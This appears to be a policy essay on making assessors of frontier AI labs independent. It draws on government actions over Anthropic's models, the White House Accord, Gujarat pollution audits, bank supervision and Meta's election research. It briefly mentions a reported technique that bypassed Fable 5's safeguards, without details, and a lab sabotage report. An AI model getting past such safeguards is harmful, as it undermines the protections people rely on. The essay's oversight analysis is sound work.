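Anthropic's tests are relevant because a safeguard matters less if people can easily get the same help elsewhere. But the Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release. If people could easily remove Fable 5's safeguards, the government would have had good reason to intervene. The disagreement is about how much the bypass made possible, and outsiders could settle it only with details that might also help attackers.

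Officials apparently had evidence from CAISI as well. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, and Fall received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Yet Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. It describes a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, some of whom wanted the models restored quickly. The people making the decision did not have to listen to CAISI, despite its access and expertise.

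Anthropic responded by training a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong," but the public has only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion. This is a documented case of a government institute checking a fix before a model returned to the market, but not of one finding the flaw before the first release.

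The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). His statement did not explain what standard the model had failed or how it now met that standard. When the controls began, Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig.

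The US lifted the controls after Anthropic made a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised officials early access to models and safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. These resources could make the tests much better, but they would also make government testers depend on a lab for computing power, as METR does. Still, Anthropic would find it hard to refuse to cooperate with officials who had just shut down its best models.

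The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw a model, but CAISI, part of the same department, had no legal right to test one. The administration was in a separate legal dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. Without the evidence behind the decision, the public can't tell whether the dispute affected it.

### A secret framework for testing

On June 26, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. It launched the model broadly on July 9, after the administration reportedly approved. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can't treat such requests as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but it accepts that restricting Anthropic's models may have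 been legitimate. It mainly objects that no law sets the standard or gives companies a clear way to appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* similarly described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 4, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies met officials to review the current draft, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

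The companies being tested could therefore comment on the rules, while independent researchers could not read them. There are good reasons to keep some of the material secret, since detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers, and a lab that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But those reasons don't explain why the public can't know which models the framework covers, who makes the decision or what happens if a model fails.

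The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether labs can still share models with foreign governments. A restriction on sharing could end the early access that led to most of UK AISI's useful findings about American models. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent assessments.

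### The White House Accord's auditors

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised strong internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord's text also suggested that Congress might eventually turn these steps into law.

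In December the companies agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. (SpaceX now owns xAI and appears in its place.)

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
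| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

The companies have promised to hire an auditor by a certain date, but they have no deadline for finishing an audit. The task force that oversees the accord has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't fine a company that misses a deadline. It could still put pressure on companies through other parts of the government, as the Commerce Department showed in June.

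The pledge also lets each company choose its auditor. OpenAI has already presented its restricted embedded pilots as fulfilling the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance services and would gain from a requirement for accreditation, but the question is fair. A company could meet the deadline by hiring either an expert body with broad access or a firm that only checks whether the company's paperwork is complete.

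Under the accord, the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Directors can act on a serious warning, so the reports may be highly relevant. But no published deadline requires a company to show its audit to the public or the government.

An earlier set of White House pledges gives some idea of what to expect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues used companies' public disclosures to score them on eight commitments made in 2023. The scores varied widely, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Outsiders will be able to check just as easily whether each company has hired an auditor by December 31, but they can check what the auditor found only if the company publishes it.

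## Which rules have kept paid assessors honest?

The companies that signed the White House Accord will each choose and pay their own auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat once did the same for pollution audits, and an experiment there provides the best evidence on how well this arrangement works and how to improve it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which changed the rules for about half of 473 plants and compared the auditors' readings with independent ones.

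### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court began requiring yearly audits of plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

The court had tried to prevent abuse by requiring audit teams to have scientific qualifications and renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

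These safeguards did not stop plants from shopping for lenient auditors, and the prices they paid suggest that many did. Under the old rules, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At that price an auditor could not have taken all the required samples, so auditors probably made up some of the readings. The regulator trusted the audits so little that it hardly reviewed them.

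Duflo and colleagues designed new rules with the regulator and applied them to 233 randomly chosen plants in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 plants kept the old rules. The reform had four parts.

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Fixed pay from a central pool.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The money came from funds raised for the study, so no auditor depended on a plant for payment.
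- **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to check a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- **Accuracy bonuses.** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

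Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Some results in the table are in standard deviations, which measure how much readings vary from plant to plant.

| Outcome | Under the old rules | Effect of the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80% |
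| Gap between auditors' readings and repeat checks | Auditors' readings 0.30 standard deviations too low | Gap smaller by 0.21 standard deviations |
| Pollution about six months after the last audits | | 0.21 standard deviations lower |
| Readings truly within the limit at that time | 57% | 3 percentage points higher, which could be chance |

Under the old rules, many of the false readings fell just below the limit, low enough to satisfy the law but not so low as to look suspicious. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. The reform therefore changed how existing auditors behaved, rather than only attracting honest ones.

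The fall in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Plants just over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Similarly, rules that make assessors more truthful will do little to change a lab's behavior if nobody acts on the findings.

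### Why the parts of the reform are hard to separate

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, because there were too few plants to test each part separately. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors might pocket higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked it. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements.

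The evidence for two of the parts on their own is weaker. When the bonuses began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, which suggests that the bonuses made auditors more candid. But nobody randomized the timing, so something else that changed at the start of the year might explain the jump. Audit firms with a recent repeat check at one of their plants also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, which is tentative evidence that checks help even when the plant chooses the auditor.

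Gujarat adopted the reform across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, adds that academic auditors recheck the work and that the new policy cited the experiment. 3ie thinks adoption was possible partly because the regulator took part from the start and partly because plants, auditors and officials agreed that the old system was failing.

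Neither organization has reported a new measurement of false readings since 2015, so the long-term effect is uncertain. Duflo and colleagues warned that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also use random selection and bar auditors from projects where they have personal or financial ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. At the end of 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing an agency to run the system. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will need pooled fees as well, because auditors become lenient when their income depends on satisfying clients.

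### Funders with opposing interests

The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 1980, studies how vehicle emissions affect health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry each provide about half of its core budget. A carmaker might welcome a finding that exhaust is fairly harmless, while a regulator that has proposed strict limits might prefer the opposite. Either funder is likely to object if the institute favors the other, whereas a trial paid for only by the drug's maker has no opposing funder to object.

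The institute also separates the people who choose research from those who judge it. An independent board appoints two committees of scientists. The Research Committee invites proposals, selects projects and oversees them. The Review Committee has no part in those choices and publishes its own commentary on the results. *The National Morbidity, Mortality, and Air Pollution Study* (Samet, Zeger and colleagues, 2000), which reported on illness and death from air pollution in the United States, appeared in the same volume as the Review Committee's commentary. The funders have some influence over the questions because they can suggest subjects, but they can't pick the researchers or block a result.

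The institute's hardest test involved two studies that the EPA used in 1997 to justify limits on fine particles in the air. The Harvard Six Cities study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society had found that people in more polluted places died at higher rates. DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) notes that the Cancer Society study was central to setting the limits. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the underlying data. Harvard had promised its participants confidentiality, so it asked the institute to arrange an independent check.

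The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* describes how a team under Daniel Krewski reanalyzed the study in two stages. The team first compared a sample of the data with the original records and tried to reproduce the published numbers. It then tested whether the findings held up under other statistical models.

The team found that 928 person-years of observation and 14 deaths were missing from the Six Cities data, but correcting this made no important difference. Death rates were still about 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. The second stage also largely confirmed the original results. However, pollution seemed to harm better-educated people less, and sulfur dioxide was also linked to deaths, so fine particles might not be the only cause.

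The Six Cities check is a useful model for secret evidence. A third body that both Harvard and industry could accept saw everything, so industry did not have to trust Harvard or be given its confidential records. METR did something similar on a smaller scale when it read Anthropic's sabotage report with and without redactions, but Anthropic chose METR, and nobody with an opposing interest had a say.

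The Health Effects Institute has also corrected research it paid for. In 2002, investigators at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found a problem in the statistical model behind most studies of daily pollution and health, including the one by Samet and colleagues. The institute published revised analyses, with commentaries by special panels.

The institute has a good record, but nobody has compared it with an otherwise identical body that had only one funder, so the evidence for its structure is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Its methods are also slow. Krewski's team reported in July 2000, three years after the EPA set the limits, and an AI lab replaces its best model several times in that time.

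The closest equivalents in AI lack funders with opposing interests. Labs and philanthropists pay for the AI Safety Fund, and the labs' association now runs it. Adding a government as a funder would help only if it wanted different answers than the labs do, which is doubtful if it also wants its AI industry to grow. This kind of joint funding probably suits shared scientific questions, such as how well a test predicts real harm, better than urgent verdicts on one company's model.

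### Bank examiners who became deferential

Amodei and Anthropic compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, which is less reassuring than they may have intended. Bank supervisors have often been too deferential, even though banks cannot send them away.

In 2009, after the financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York invited David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what its supervisors had missed (Beim, 2014, Senate testimony). The resulting report found that supervisors had often shown "excessive deference to banks" and had pursued problems less forcefully as a result. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

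According to the report described in Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, examiners deferred to bankers because they needed good relationships with them to do their jobs and believed that avoiding confrontation helped. METR has given a similar reason for holding back some criticism of labs.

Beim was also a commissioned assessor. Senior officers at the New York Fed asked him to delete the remark about capture. He refused, and the remark stayed in, but the report remained confidential at first.

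The report relied on interviews, so it can't show how much deference affected decisions, and people looking back on a crisis may judge the supervisors too harshly. People also disagree about how much changed afterward. At a 2014 U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-570*), a senator cited former employees' complaints as a sign of "business as usual" at the New York Fed.

One possible remedy is rotation, which moves examiners to another bank before relationships become too comfortable, though each new examiner then has to learn how the bank works. Rotation alone is not enough. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three years in a row at a plant, but the plant could choose a lenient replacement.

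American state-chartered banks provide better evidence. Many of them alternate between state and federal supervisors on a fixed schedule, so a bank cannot arrange for the more lenient supervisor to come in a bad year. Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did, and banks reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal supervision. This shows that the choice of supervisor matters a lot and that a second supervisor can find problems the first let pass. It doesn't show that moving individual examiners makes them stricter.

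AI labs might find it more practical to alternate between organizations than to rotate individuals. METR has only six people with employee-like access to Anthropic, and replacing them all every year would lose much of what they had learned. A second organization could instead recheck one important finding each year.

### Meta's election studies

Meta, then called Facebook, worked with outside academics on experiments that changed what users saw before the 2020 US election. The research shows how independent a company's invited researchers can be if the company makes careful promises and mostly keeps them.

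Facebook (2020) said the team would register its hypotheses and plans in advance, publish the results in open-access journals, and give other researchers data without names attached. The journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) reported that the academics took no money from the company, which covered only the participants' costs, and did not need its approval to publish. The academics registered more than a dozen studies on four subjects, which they chose after initial meetings with the company, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. The subjects were political polarization, political participation, knowledge and misperceptions, and trust in democratic institutions.

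Meta also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project and comment publicly. The first papers, published in 2023, found that changes to the feeds strongly affected what people saw and how they used the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

Michael Wagner concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but was "independence by permission" and should not be a model for future work, in a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views* adds that he found flaws in the process but thought Meta had largely kept its promises. People on the project gave a similar warning about repeating the model, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a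 model for research on big tech?*

Meta still had some influence that the promises did not cover. According to Wagner in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Meta's researchers expected the experiments with users' feeds to show only small effects, and they pushed to finish those papers first. The first papers attract the most attention, and small effects weaken the case for regulation, so the order of publication matters even though it can't change a result. Advance registration would not have revealed this pressure, which readers know about because someone was observing the project.

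The company could also promote its own interpretation. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stressed the lack of detectable effects on polarization and attitudes. Academics who had worked on the studies disagreed with Meta's account, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. They were free to disagree publicly because Meta had no power over what they said.

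A contract can protect researchers during a project, but it doesn't oblige the company to start another. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* criticizes Meta for setting up no such partnership for the 2024 election and for making its platforms harder for academics to study.

Labs could easily use an observer too. The observer could report, without publishing any secrets, that a lab had steered an assessor toward a safe subject, delayed a meeting or argued over a redaction. Unlike Meta, the lab should not choose the observer itself.

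### Proposals for AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues borrow many of their ideas from financial auditing. An auditor would not rely heavily on one client or sell consulting to the labs it audits. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a lab. If a lab refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count that against the lab. A nonprofit oversight body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation.

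Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, which show how much an auditor has taken on trust. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the lab tells them. The second requires more private information and covers the whole company. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the lab, but nobody yet knows how to do audits at that level or the third. Even a fully independent auditor would therefore have to accept some of a lab's statements for now.

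The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. Under it, pay should not depend on results, and assessors must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The forum wants labs and assessors to use it as a minimum for their contracts, which would make it harder for a lab to find an assessor with weaker terms. The forum's founders include METR, SecureBio, Transluce and AVERI, so the assessors wrote the rules for themselves. They have relevant experience, but also a reason to avoid rules they would find expensive.

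AEF-1 would not have solved the main problem in Gujarat, because it still lets a lab replace a strict assessor. Disclosing the resulting pressure on assessors doesn't remove it. Brundage and colleagues recognize this and want ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the audited company. They suggest charging insurers, business customers or the whole industry, or having a regulator run a common fund.

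Credit ratings offer some support for changing who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Insurers, like investors, would want an accurate estimate of risk, but a policy normally has a maximum payout. An insurer that can lose at most $1 billion has no financial reason to distinguish a $10 billion disaster from one that kills millions of people.

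Brundage and colleagues thought the evidence was too thin to recommend one method, and called for progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes something more specific. Labs would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start by bringing its founding members together. Pooling would make an assessor less dependent on any one lab, but the money would still come from the labs as a group. If the labs also controlled the fund or chose the assessors, the plan would lack the part of Gujarat's reform that stopped plants from seeking out lenient auditors.

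*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, proposes that governments create a market for evaluations. Governments would pay outside groups to develop tests, accredit good evaluators and perhaps take on some of their legal liability for the first few years. They could also require labs to register their internal safety tests in advance.

Thurnherr and colleagues' most useful idea for independence is that a public body could negotiate access to a lab on an evaluator's behalf, so the evaluator would have less reason to fear losing the lab's goodwill. That body would need the power to insist on access, which CAISI lacks. Thurnherr and colleagues would keep some work inside government, such as tests that need classified information about weapons, and pay outsiders for work such as trials with novices. They also warn that detailed official guidance could discourage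 evaluators from trying new methods.

### What makes AI harder

**There are few labs.** Gujarat's auditors could lose one plant and still have plenty of work. In other fields, a client often counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An assessor whose only income came from six labs, in equal shares, would get 16.7% from each, which is above either limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors should also serve other kinds of companies.

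Having few labs also weakens random checks. If each report has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who files false reports on ten plants has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one rechecked. An assessor of AI labs who writes three false reports a year has only a 49% chance. With so few reports, an oversight body might need to recheck most of them.

**There are few qualified assessors.** Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialized organizations had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety. These organizations also have different skills, so it would be pointless to randomly assign a biology test to a group that specializes in testing for deception. A public body could still choose at random among the groups qualified for a particular test, as long as there were at least two.

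**Labs release updates quickly.** In Gujarat, repeat checks typically took place 10 days after the audit, when a plant's pollution was usually still similar. A lab may change its model or safeguards within 10 days. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same input. A fair check would need a saved copy of the exact system and enough repeated tests to tell an assessor's error from chance. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse when a lab makes an important change.

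**AI assessments can be harder to check.** Gujarat's auditors and checkers used the same procedures and compared their readings with a published legal limit. AI assessors often keep their test questions private, and labs keep much of their evidence private, so a second assessor may not be able to repeat the first one's work. Many of the risks also have no agreed limit.

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Britain, the European Union, Japan and the United States. They want shared methods for evaluating advanced AI so that measurements are easier to compare. Shared methods would also make assessments easier to repeat, but labs could still choose who does the first one.

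Accuracy bonuses are the hardest part to copy, because nobody knows the true chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. Paying assessors for agreeing with one another could reward shared mistakes. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative to checks, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. For AI, a public body could give assessors a model with a planted flaw and pay more to those who find it. This would test their skill and candor on known problems, but the dangerous flaws might be ones nobody thought to plant.

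The evidence for each of these rules varies in strength, and labs have adopted few of the stronger ones.

| Rule | Pressure it removes | Evidence for it | Use in AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the assessor | The need to please a client to be hired again | Strong, as part of Gujarat's package | Labs usually choose; the European Commission can appoint experts in some cases |
| Fixed pay from a common pool | Fees that reward leniency or skipped work | Strong, as part of Gujarat's package | Labs have pooled money for research, but still arrange their own assessments |
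| Random repeat checks | The temptation to cut corners when nobody will notice | Strong as part of the package; tentative alone | A proposal for an oversight body |
| Bonuses for accuracy | The lack of any reward for careful work | Suggestive timing in Gujarat | Hard to use for risks with no known right answer |
| Funders with opposing interests | One funder's preference for a particular answer | The Health Effects Institute's good record, without a controlled comparison | Britain's Alignment Project mixes public and lab money, but their interests may not conflict |
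| Separate committees to choose and review research | Reluctance to criticize a project one selected | The same record | Some labs have internal review groups, which are not independent |
| Rotation or alternating supervisors | Friendship and deference | Different supervisors reach different verdicts on banks; Gujarat's three-year limit was not enough | Difficult with so few assessors |
| Advance registration and a right to publish | Suppression of unwelcome results | Meta largely kept such promises in 2020, but did not repeat the project | The trial of novices in a laboratory was registered; METR's embedded work at Anthropic is free of a veto |
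| An outside observer | Hidden influence over subjects and timing | The observer revealed Meta's push to finish certain papers first | Transluce plans to report OpenAI's refusals itself |
| Disclosure of terms and conflicts, as in AEF-1 | None directly, but readers can allow for the pressure | Limited | Transluce will describe its OpenAI pilot under AEF-1 |
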